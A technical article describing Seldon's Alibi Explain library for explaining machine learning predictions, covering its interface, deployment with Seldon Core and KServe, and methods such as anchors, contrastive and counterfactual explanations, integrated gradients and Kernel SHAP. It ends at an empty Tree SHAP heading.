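# Alibi Explain: Seldon's Python library for explaining machine learning predictions

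## What the library is and how it is built

Alibi Explain is a Python library for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. Seldon Technologies, a company founded in London in 2014 that sells software for running trained models in production, released the first version in May 2019. The library applies one of thirteen explanation methods to a trained classification or regression model, using the same few commands for each method. Researchers outside Seldon had already published most of these methods. Seldon mainly implemented, tested and documented them, and made them run next to a live model. *Alibi Explain* (2021), a seven-page paper in the Journal of Machine Learning Research by Janis Klaise, Arnaud Van Looveren, Giovanni Vacanti and Alexandru Coca, describes the design. All four did the work at Seldon.

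A trained model returns a label or a number without giving a reason for it. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, a developer who suspects a bug wants to know which inputs drove the decision, and the applicant wants to know what would have to change to get approved. A regulator may want to know how the model treats age or income across all applicants. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, reported on a workshop where academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers discussed these different needs. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, found that most explanations in use went to engineers debugging their own model, and few to the people the model affected. Alibi fits that pattern, because its output is a Python object that somebody has to put into words before a loan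 applicant can use it.

Klaise and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough, partly because audiences differ and partly because a method used alone can give uninformative or misleading results. In an earlier workshop paper, *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) recommended asking several questions about each prediction: which training examples influenced it most, which features keep it from changing, what smallest change to the input would change it, and how much each feature contributed. The library provides separate methods for answering these questions, but no function that runs several of them and reconciles their results when they disagree.

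Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation. Seldon's *Introduction* to the library gives the example of risk analysts who check that a model relies on the same features they would use. If the data reflect the analysts' own bias, the model will pass this check and remain biased.

### Kinds of method

Every explainer in the library is post-hoc, meaning it explains a model that has already been trained and was not designed to be interpretable. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example by identifying the pixels that must stay unchanged for a photo to keep the label "cat". A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset, for example by plotting predicted bike rentals against temperature.

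The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. A white-box method needs the model's internals, such as its gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) or the branches of its decision trees, and is usually faster because it uses them. Here "black-box" describes only the access a method needs, whereas in ordinary usage a "black box" is a model too complicated for a person to follow.

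In code, a black-box model is a function that takes a NumPy array (Python's standard grid of numbers) and returns another, according to Seldon's *White-box and black-box models*. The first dimension of the input is the number of instances in the batch. The `predict` method of a model from scikit-learn, a common Python library for classical machine learning, already has this form. A PyTorch neural network needs a short wrapper that converts arrays to PyTorch's format and back. The function can do anything internally, including call a remote server.

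Contrastive explanations, basic counterfactuals and counterfactuals guided by prototypes fall between the two kinds. They can work with only a prediction function, but they search for an altered input by following the slope of the model's output, so they assume that the model is differentiable. This is reasonable for a neural network but not for a random forest, whose output moves in jumps and is flat in between, leaving no slope to follow. A random forest still meets the formal definition of a black-box model, so users can't tell from the function's type that the assumption fails.

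### Initialise, fit, explain

Seldon modelled the interface on scikit-learn. An explainer is an object that applies one method to one model, and using it takes three steps. For anchors, which are if-then rules that almost always keep the prediction the same when the other features change, the code looks like this:

```python
explainer = AnchorTabular(model.predict, feature_names)
explainer.fit(training_rows)
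explanation = explainer.explain(one_row)
```

The first line initialises the explainer. A black-box method receives a prediction function, as here, while a white-box method receives the model itself, such as a TensorFlow network. The second line is needed only for methods that learn from training data. Anchors need it for tables but not for text or images, and basic counterfactuals never need it. The third line computes the explanation, which for a black-box method involves querying the model repeatedly with altered versions of the input.

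An explainer returns an `Explanation` object with two parts, `data` and `meta`. In Klaise and colleagues' example, which uses measurements of iris flowers, `data` holds the rule "petal width above 1.80 cm and sepal width at most 2.80 cm". It also holds the rule's precision, 0.98 (how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds), and its coverage, 0.32 (the share of cases to which the rule applies). The `meta` part holds the method's name, type and settings, including the minimum precision required of the rule, 0.95. One call converts the whole object to JSON, a plain text format that logging systems can store. Every method returns this two-part object, but the fields inside `data` differ, so code written to read an anchor rule cannot read a set of attributions.

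Klaise and colleagues call the metadata an audit trail because an explanation depends on its settings. A threshold of 0.8, for example, could have produced a shorter rule, so anyone reviewing a stored explanation a year later needs to know which threshold applied. The term is generous, though. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.api.interfaces* the metadata have five standard fields, for the explainer's name, its type, the scope of the explanation, the parameters and the version of Alibi. None of these records which model made the prediction, what data it learned from, when the request came or who sent it, so an organisation that has to answer to an auditor must log those details itself. The settings may also not be enough to repeat the computation. In the iris example the random seed is `None`, so a second run would draw different samples.

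### The methods

On the package page for version 0.9.6, the current one, Seldon sorts the thirteen methods as follows.

| Method | Model access | Scope | Task | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated local effects | black-box | global | classification, regression | tables (numerical features only) |
| Partial dependence | black-box; white-box for scikit-learn | global | classification, regression | tables |
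| Partial dependence variance | black-box; white-box for scikit-learn | global | classification, regression | tables |
| Permutation importance | black-box | global | classification, regression | tables |
| Anchors | black-box | local | classification | tables, text, images |
| Contrastive explanations | differentiable black-box; white-box for TensorFlow | local | classification | tables (numerical features only), images |
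| Counterfactuals | differentiable black-box; white-box for TensorFlow | local | classification | tables (numerical features only), images |
| Prototype counterfactuals | differentiable black-box; white-box for TensorFlow | local | classification | tables, images |
| Reinforcement-learning counterfactuals | black-box | local | classification | tables, images |
| Integrated gradients | white-box (TensorFlow) | local | classification, regression | tables, text, images |
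| Kernel SHAP | black-box | local, global | classification, regression | tables |
| Tree SHAP | white-box (tree models) | local, global | classification, regression | tables |
| Similarity explanations | white-box | local | classification, regression | tables, text, images |

Only some of the thirteen methods apply in any given case. Anchors are the only option for someone who can query a text classifier but can't see inside it. Anchors, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals don't work for regression, because they need a class to preserve or change. The library can therefore be used to show a loan applicant what to do differently only if the bank's model outputs a decision, or if the bank applies a cut-off to the score and explains the resulting decision.

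Besides its explainers, Alibi Explain includes three smaller tools, which Seldon's *Algorithm Overview* defines. A trust score divides an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class, so a higher score means a more trustworthy prediction. The linearity measure takes inputs near a given instance and compares the model's outputs for weighted mixtures of them with the same mixtures of its outputs for the individual inputs. ProtoSelect condenses a dataset into a small set of representative examples, which can serve as a simple nearest-neighbour classifier.

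### Running an explainer beside a live model

Klaise and colleagues compare Alibi with four other explanation libraries in a table, where Alibi has a mark in all seven columns, including one for deployment options. They chose the columns, so the table is weak evidence of quality, but they thought deployment set the library apart.

Seldon's 2020 paper describes an arrangement with two services. One holds the model and receives requests at an address ending in `/predict`. The other holds the explainer, stores the model's address, and receives requests at `/explain`. When an application sends a data point to `/explain`, the explainer generates altered versions, sends them to `/predict` as any client would, and builds the explanation from the predictions it gets back. Black-box methods suit this arrangement because a deployed model usually returns only predictions. Each explanation adds traffic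 to the model, so the serving system can start more copies of it when many explanation requests arrive, or the operator can point the explainer at a duplicate so that its requests don't compete with ordinary predictions.

Seldon built this into Seldon Core, its own system for serving models on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a cluster of machines), and into KFServing, an open-source serving system that Google, IBM, Bloomberg, NVIDIA and Seldon began in 2019, according to Cloud Native Now's *Open Source KServe AI Inference Platform Becomes CNCF Project* (2025). Its developers renamed it KServe in 2021 (Kubeflow, *KServe*, 2021). In KServe's worked example, *Anchors Tabular Explanation for Income Prediction*, a request to the model about a 39-year-old returns "low salary". The same request to the explainer returns the rule "never married and employed by a state government", with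 a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.0147, which means the rule applies to about 1.5% of cases. The example still loads an explainer image from version 0.12.1. KServe removed its dependency on Alibi in the next version, 0.13, in May 2024 (KServe, 2024).

To put an explainer on the server, the developer fits it locally and saves it to disk. The saved file leaves out the model, which the server supplies again on loading. Seldon's *Saving and loading* describes this feature as experimental and limited to some explainers, and strongly advises loading with the same versions of Alibi, Python and other packages used for saving. Seldon's *Model Explanations* for Seldon Core 1 accordingly fixes Alibi at version 0.6.4, from February 2022, and its original explainer server needs files saved under Python 3.7. Seldon Core 2 moved explainers to a newer server, MLServer. According to Seldon's *Explainability*,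 they can explain a whole pipeline there as well as a single model.

The other difficulty is speed. Kernel SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, makes many model calls for every prediction it explains, and a global picture of the model may need thousands of explained predictions. Each prediction can be explained independently, so the library can use Ray, an open-source framework for distributed computing, to spread batches of them across many processors. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of model calls. In *How Seldon’s Alibi and Ray make Model Explainability Easy and Scalable*, a post written jointly with Seldon, Chambers describes a test with 2,560 predictions on one machine with 32 virtual processors, and then on two. He reports linear scaling, with the gains tailing off as the hardware reached its limit.

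Seldon's production platforms came with only some of the library's explainers. Seldon Core 1 supports six: anchors for tables, text and images, Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and integrated gradients. For the commercial Enterprise Platform, Seldon's *Model Explanations* lists four, the three kinds of anchor and Kernel SHAP, and a later edition omits anchors for text. Users could package a custom explainer, but none of these lists includes a counterfactual method, which would tell a rejected applicant, for example, what to change.

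### How the library grew

The change log (Seldon, 2024) starts on 3 May 2019 with version 0.1.0, which included work on anchors, contrastive explanations and trust scores. Counterfactuals followed within the month. Version 0.4.0 added Kernel SHAP in March 2020 and replaced the plain dictionary with an `Explanation` object. Tree SHAP, integrated gradients and accumulated local effects followed that June. Apart from trust scores, these are the eight methods in the 2021 paper, counting the two kinds of counterfactual separately.

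Version 0.6.1, released in September 2021, added a counterfactual method that works on models without gradients, such as random forests, as well as on neural networks. Seldon's *Alibi Explain v0.6.1 Released* describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate generator by trial and error from the model's predictions alone. Once trained, the generator produces counterfactuals in batches, without a new search for each one.

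Version 0.7.0, released in May 2022, added similarity explanations, which justify a prediction by pointing to the training examples that the model treats as most similar to the input. The release also added ProtoSelect, according to Seldon's *Alibi Explain v0.7.0*. The 2020 paper recommended influence functions, a technique for estimating how much each training example affected a prediction, and work on them appears in the change log as early as 2019. No released version has an explainer for influence functions, and similarity explanations are the nearest substitute.

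The later additions were global methods. Partial dependence, added in version 0.8.0 in September 2022, plots the average prediction as one or two features vary. Seldon's *Alibi Explain v0.8.0* stresses that the method accepts any black-box model, whereas scikit-learn's version accepts only scikit-learn models. Version 0.9.0, in January 2023, added two methods that summarize a feature's importance as a single number. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops. Seldon notes that it suits development better than live use because it requires the true answers. Partial dependence variance measures how much the partial dependence curve varies, which doesn't require the true answers.

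Later releases brought fixes, small extensions and compatibility updates. Two aims from the 2021 paper were only partly met. Klaise and colleagues planned to extend Ray to every method, but Seldon's current table marks only Kernel SHAP as distributed, although the code also has a distributed class for anchors on tables. They also wanted to support PyTorch models as fully as TensorFlow models. Similarity explanations and the reinforcement-learning counterfactuals support both frameworks, but integrated gradients still works only with TensorFlow.

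## Rules and altered inputs: anchors, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

Anchors, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals all come from altering an input and checking how the model responds, so the results depend on which alterations the explainer tries.

### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed the method to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier technique. LIME fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour near one input, but it doesn't show how far from that input the linear model still holds. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, so a reader may wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in a review that calls a film "not good". The anchor for the same sentence is the pair of words "not" and "bad", and it applies only when both are present. The model then almost always predicts a positive review.

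To make this exact, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $A$ a rule that $x$ satisfies. Let $D$ be a distribution of altered versions $z$ of the input, and $D(z|A)$ the same distribution restricted to versions that satisfy the rule. Then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = E_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = E_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big],$$

where $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Both quantities are therefore probabilities over altered inputs. The search looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95. It can only estimate precision from samples, so the formal requirement is that $\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05.

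The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the search builds them up step by step:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. It extends each rule it currently holds by one condition that is true of $x$, which gives a set of candidates.
3. It samples altered inputs and queries the model to find the most precise candidates. A bandit procedure, named after the problem of finding the best of several slot machines, decides where to sample. It repeatedly compares the candidate with the best estimate so far against the rival that could still turn out better, and stops when the gap in their confidence bounds is small enough. Clearly bad candidates therefore use up few queries.
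4. It keeps several of the best candidates (ten in the paper) and returns to step 2. Keeping several, which programmers call beam search, means that one bad early choice doesn't ruin the result.

In the Iris example from Klaise and colleagues, the explainer splits each flower measurement at its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which produces conditions such as "petal width above 1.80 cm". The final rule combines that condition with a sepal width of at most 2.80 cm. When the explainer kept both widths in those ranges and drew the other measurements from the training flowers, the model predicted the same species 98% of the time. The petal width condition alone must have fallen short of the required 95%, or the search couldn't confirm that it reached that level. Otherwise the search would have chosen the shorter rule, because it covers more flowers.

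The coverage of 0.32 doesn't fit the library's own definition. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of the method, defines coverage as the proportion of the population that satisfies the rule. For petal width, 1.80 cm is the 75th percentile, so at most about a quarter of the flowers can meet the first condition, and fewer still can meet both. Klaise and colleagues don't explain the figure.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tabular data, one about income and one about whether released prisoners reoffend. Each student looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. At each stage, they guessed the model's output on ten new cases. Students who saw LIME for one dataset saw anchors for the other.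 Two further tasks used a model that answers questions about a picture. Students could reply "I don't know", and the table gives the share of correct guesses among the cases where they guessed.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Reoffending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Questions, first picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% |
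| Questions, second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% |

With one anchor, students guessed on only 43% of the income cases, compared with 89% after one LIME explanation. Multiplied by precision, this means LIME users got roughly 61% of all income cases right and 28% wrong, while anchor users got 43% right and none wrong. Anchors mainly helped people know when not to guess. Anchor users were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction rather than 28.5. After a second explanation, their lead in precision disappeared on income (87.4% with anchors, 89.9% with LIME), but on reoffending anchors led by 95.8% to 72.9%. The participants already knew what a model and a prediction are, which a rejected loan applicant may not.

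### What an anchor's precision is worth

A precision of 0.95 is measured on the altered inputs the explainer happened to generate, and the explainer generates them differently for each type of data.

For tables, the explainer keeps the features in the rule fixed and takes the others from training data. This can produce unrealistic records, such as one that combines "relationship: husband" with the rest of a woman's record. For text, Alibi offers three ways to replace the words outside the rule: a placeholder for an unknown word, a similar word with the same part of speech, or a word that a language model such as DistilBERT considers likely in that position. For images, the explainer divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and covers the patches outside the rule with their average colour or with part of another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues call their own image alterations "quite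 unrealistic", but still learned from them that the network predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence for composites with no legs or with a human body. They warn against comparing such explanations across images. A different sampling method can produce a different anchor for the same prediction, so anyone who reports an anchor should also report the sampling method.

The cut points for numerical features also matter. The Alan Turing Institute lists the loss of nuance and the arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. With coarse cuts, there may be no rule that reaches the required precision. The library then returns the best rule that falls short, so users need to check the precision field before relying on it. An empty anchor means the prediction hardly ever changes, however the explainer alters the input, which is common when one class dominates the data. A very long anchor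 usually means the input lies close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues show one with nine conditions, for a man whom the model put in the higher income class with a probability of only 0.57.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested anchors more strictly by translating boosted-tree models into logical formulas and using a solver to check whether any possible input satisfies the anchor but gets a different prediction. For a small model that classifies animals, the anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

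They then ran the check on five other datasets. The solver found a counterexample for only 3.0% of the anchors on a loan dataset, but for 80.5% on income, 84.4% and 99.4% on two datasets about reoffending, and 99.7% on German credit data. The high figures overstate the problem, because one exception anywhere in the input space is enough to fail an anchor. An anchor only has to hold for about 95% of sampled inputs, and many combinations of features never occur in real life. Ignatiev and colleagues find it unsurprising that a method which explores the neighbourhood of one input fails a test over the whole space. But the toad was a real animal in the data, so an organisation shouldn't present an anchor to a customer as a rule that the model always follows.

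Exact explanations can be long. The corrected one for the pit viper has six conditions, and on the German credit data the average length rises from 2.2 conditions to 9.0. The solver also requires the whole model as a formula, so it cannot explain a model that can only be queried over a network.

### Contrastive explanations

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took their idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms the patient has are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. For a model, a pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that alone gives the same prediction. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the prediction if added.

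To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for the addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c \cdot f_\kappa(x_0,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term compares the model's score for the original class with its highest score for any other class, and falls until another class leads by a margin $\kappa$. The two middle terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a neural network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar inputs more accurately than strange ones, so a large error suggests that the altered input is unrealistic. For a pertinent positive, the method applies a similar loss to $\delta$ alone, which must be part of the original input and which the model must still assign to the original class.

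In one example, the network reads a handwritten digit as a 3. The pertinent positive is a set of pixels that already looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that, if added, would turn the digit into a 5. A pertinent positive resembles an anchor but is tested less strictly, because the method checks the prediction only with the rest of the image blank, while the anchor search varies the rest in many ways.

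The method needs a value that means "absent". Zero is the natural choice for an image with a black background, but it is much less obvious which value should represent an absent age or income in a table. Someone has to choose that value before the explanation can be meaningful.

Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. LIME scored 86.6% on the positives, a difference of fewer than two invoices. The result for negatives is more interesting because the competing methods have no equivalent to them. But the experts judged whether an explanation suited the classification, and an explanation can sound right without describing how the network reached its answer.

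### Basic counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with people affected by automated decisions in mind. In their example, an applicant learns that a bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model.

To find such an altered input $x'$, they minimise a loss with two parts:

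$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

The first part brings the prediction close to the desired output $y'$, and the second keeps the input close to the original. Dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, reduces the penalty for changing features that vary a lot across the dataset. Adding up absolute differences favours changing a few features over changing all of them slightly. The search raises $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough to the target. Seldon's researchers put the weight on the distance instead of the prediction, which expresses the same trade-off.

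This loss allows $x'$ to be an impossible input. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals for a network that predicts law students' grades from race, previous grades and an entrance exam. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which is coded as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one counterfactual had a previous grade average of 8.4, although the students' averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7. Scaling each feature by its spread fixed the grades. They had no such remedy for images, because the nearest input with a different label is often an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different prediction.

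### Counterfactuals guided by prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, argue that a counterfactual should look like a typical member of its new class, not just like plausible data in general. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone raises the valuation above that. The altered house is close to the data as a whole, but its small floor area makes it unlike the houses worth more than £500,000.

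Their method first has the model label a sample of training data. An encoder, the compressing half of an autoencoder, turns each example into a short list of numbers. For every class other than the predicted one, the method averages the codes of the $K$ examples nearest to the input, and this average is the class's prototype. It then selects the nearest prototype and adds a term to the contrastive method's loss:

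$$L_{\mathrm{proto}} = \theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x_0+\delta)-\mathrm{proto}_j\|_2^2 .$$

This pulls the altered input towards the new class. Without an encoder, the method can use a k-d tree, a data structure for fast nearest-neighbour search, to find a training example near the input and use it as the prototype. For categorical features such as education level, it estimates how similar the categories are, places them along a line, moves along that line, and rounds to the nearest category.

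The prototype also saves queries. If the explainer can only query the model, it has to estimate the slope by nudging each feature up and down, which takes 1,568 predictions per step for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Since the prototype already guides the search towards another class, the method can drop the prediction term and query the model once per step to check whether the class has changed.

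Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals per loss function for handwritten digits, and five for each of 19 test cases in a breast tumour dataset. They introduced a measure of realism, IM1, which divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the new class by the error of one trained only on the original class. Lower values indicate more realistic counterfactuals.

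| Data | Loss | Seconds | Search steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no prototype | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Digits | autoencoder term only | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Digits | prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Digits | prototype, no prediction term | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Tumours | no prototype | 2.68 | 2,752 | 2.07 |
| Tumours | prototype | 0.35 | 253 | 0.94 |
| Tumours | prototype, no prediction term | 0.22 | 182 | 0.88 |

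The gain in speed is large and credible. Realism also improves by this measure, but for digits the average stays above 1, so even the best counterfactuals still tend to resemble the original digit slightly more than the new one. The researchers also designed the measure, and it gives better scores to counterfactuals closer to the new class, which the prototype term optimises. They didn't test whether people find the results clearer.

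The drawback is that more features change. This partly makes sense in the tumour data, which records a mean and a worst value for each property of the cell nuclei. If the worst radius grows, the mean should usually grow too. But for a loan applicant, a longer list of changes is harder to act on.

### Counterfactuals from a trained generator

The library's reinforcement-learning method trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals instead of running a new search for every input. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) describes the training.

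During training, the generator receives the encoded input, the model's prediction, a randomly chosen target class and a random set of constraints. It outputs a new code, which a decoder turns back into a row of data. The explainer forces the row to obey the constraints and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the model predicts the target class and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this reward, and the generator uses the critic's gradient to improve. The model doesn't need to be differentiable, so the method works on random forests. One penalty discourages large changes to the input, and another discourages rows whose code changes when the encoder processes them again.

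The constraints let a user fix race and sex, allow age only to rise, or limit education to certain levels. Because the generator was trained on random constraints, users can set new ones without retraining it.

Samoilescu and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets with five types of classifier, using up to 1,000 test inputs per run. They compared it with three alternatives. DiCE, in the variant shown here, changes randomly chosen features, increasing their number as needed. The second returns the nearest training example that has the target prediction. LORE learns simple rules around the input. The table shows how often each method's output got the target prediction.

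| Method | Income | Breast cancer | Forest cover | Bank marketing | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 98.6% | 99.2% | 86.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| DiCE (random) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 92.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Nearest training example | 91.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LORE | 18.1% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 9.5% |

The generator doesn't have the best score on this measure. Samoilescu and colleagues attribute LORE's poor results to its simple rules, which approximate the model's decision boundary badly, so an input that changes the rules' prediction often doesn't change the model's. The generator makes smaller changes to numerical features, averaging 0.19 standardised units on the income data, compared with 1.76 for DiCE. DiCE changes fewer categorical features on all four datasets that have them. The researchers measured realism by comparing the distribution of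 counterfactuals with that of real members of the target class, and the results vary by dataset and class. For the positive class in the income data, real training examples naturally do much better (0.13 against 0.43, where lower is better).

The clear advantage is speed. After training, all counterfactuals for a run are ready within a few seconds. Training took 100,000 steps with 128 rows each, so if every step uses a fresh batch, the model has to classify about 12.8 million altered rows before the first explanation. That much training makes sense for a bank that explains thousands of decisions from one stable model, but much less for someone who wants to understand a few predictions.

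The method also produced plausible digits and faces, although the researchers show only samples and note that the autoencoder limits image quality. Their paper also defines a reward for regression, but Seldon lists the library's version for classification only. Also in 2021, Chen, Silvestri and colleagues developed ReLAX, a separate reinforcement-learning method that treats a counterfactual as a sequence of decisions. They tested it on both classification and regression and report that it changes fewer features than existing methods.

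### Advice that a person could follow

A counterfactual can be valid, small and realistic but still useless as advice. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white. Students can't act on that, but it is good evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. However, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of many ways to change the result.

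The search can also end in different places. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result, since a single run may get stuck in a poor solution. They also suggest offering people several of the different counterfactuals it finds. The trained generator always gives the same answer for the same input and constraints, so Samoilescu and colleagues get variety by sampling the constraints. This lowers the share of valid results, from 86.8% to 76.6% on the forest data. Three of their five counterfactuals for a man with a master's degree remove the degree, which he could prevent only by ruling out that change in advance.

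Constraints on individual features solve only part of the problem, because they don't capture how features depend on each other. In the main example from Samoilescu and colleagues, a 40-year-old high school graduate in sales would reach the higher income class with a master's degree and a white-collar job. The user allowed his age to rise to 45, but he is still 40 in the counterfactual, even though the degree would take years to earn. Counterfactuals also describe how the current model responds to different inputs, not what causes outcomes in the world. A bank may replace its model during the five years an applicant spends following the advice.

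## Scores and examples: integrated gradients, SHAP, accumulated local effects and similarity

Attributions measure how much each feature contributed to a decision, such as rejecting an applicant, whereas a counterfactual shows what would change the decision. Every attribution is relative to a baseline, such as a black image or the average applicant. In integrated gradients and the two SHAP methods, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

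### Integrated gradients

The simplest way to score a feature is to take the gradient at the input, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails. In their example, a network with one feature has an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it caused the whole rise. Their method instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

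$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. The second equation is the sum rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

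The explainer approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues space the points evenly and find that 20 to 300 are usually enough to get within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by adding up the attributions, and can use more points if the sum is inaccurate. According to Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, the library uses 50 points by default and places them by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which chooses positions and weights that suit smooth curves. For a classifier, the user must choose which class's score to explain. For text, the explainer works on the embedding layer, where the network represents each word as a list of numbers, because there is no halfway point between two words.

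Integrated gradients has exposed real faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This happened because the network's architecture didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the word "charles" was a trigger for "yes or no". In both cases the scores only had to reveal something odd, which the developers could then check in the model.

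### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $M$ features, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the features in the set $S$. The value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The bracket measures how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins a set. The formula averages this change over all sets of the same size, and then over all sizes.

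Two problems make the formula hard to use directly. Most models can't accept an input with missing features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* describes how the method gets around both. It replaces the missing features with values from a background dataset and averages the resulting predictions. It then samples some of the sets and fits a linear model to them, choosing the scores that minimise

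$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big[f(S) - \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

with $f(S)$ measured from the average output over the background data. With four features, the weight $\pi$ is 0.25 for sets of one or three features and 0.125 for sets of two. Very small and very large sets count most because they show what a feature does almost alone, or what the model loses without it. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match the model exactly there, which enforces the sum rule. If the regression used every set, it would return the exact Shapley values for that background dataset.

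For a model with $M$ features, the explainer samples $2M + 2{,}048$ sets of features by default. That is enough to cover all 1,024 possible sets for a model with ten features. A model with 20 features has over a million sets, of which the explainer samples 2,088. With 300 background rows, explaining one prediction then requires running the model on about 626,000 altered rows. Seldon advises users to vary the number of samples and the background data before deployment to see how much the scores change.

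The code that does this comes from shap, a separate open-source package. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers module* describes the library's `KernelShap` as a wrapper around shap's own class. Alibi's main addition is to let users group the columns that encode a category, so that they change together and share one score. Marital status, for example, often reaches a model as several columns of zeros and ones, one per status, and an explainer that treats these columns separately can create a record of a person who is both married and divorced. Alibi can also shrink a large background dataset automatically, spread the work over several processors, and return the result in its standard `Explanation` object.

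For classifiers, users can ask for scores on the log-odds scale, where contributions add up more naturally than probabilities do. In Seldon's sample output, the average for one class is 0.74, the four features contribute 0.83, 0.12, −0.08 and 0.62, and the total is the model's output of 2.24. The score of 0.83 is a change in log-odds, not an increase of 83 percentage points in probability.

### Tree SHAP

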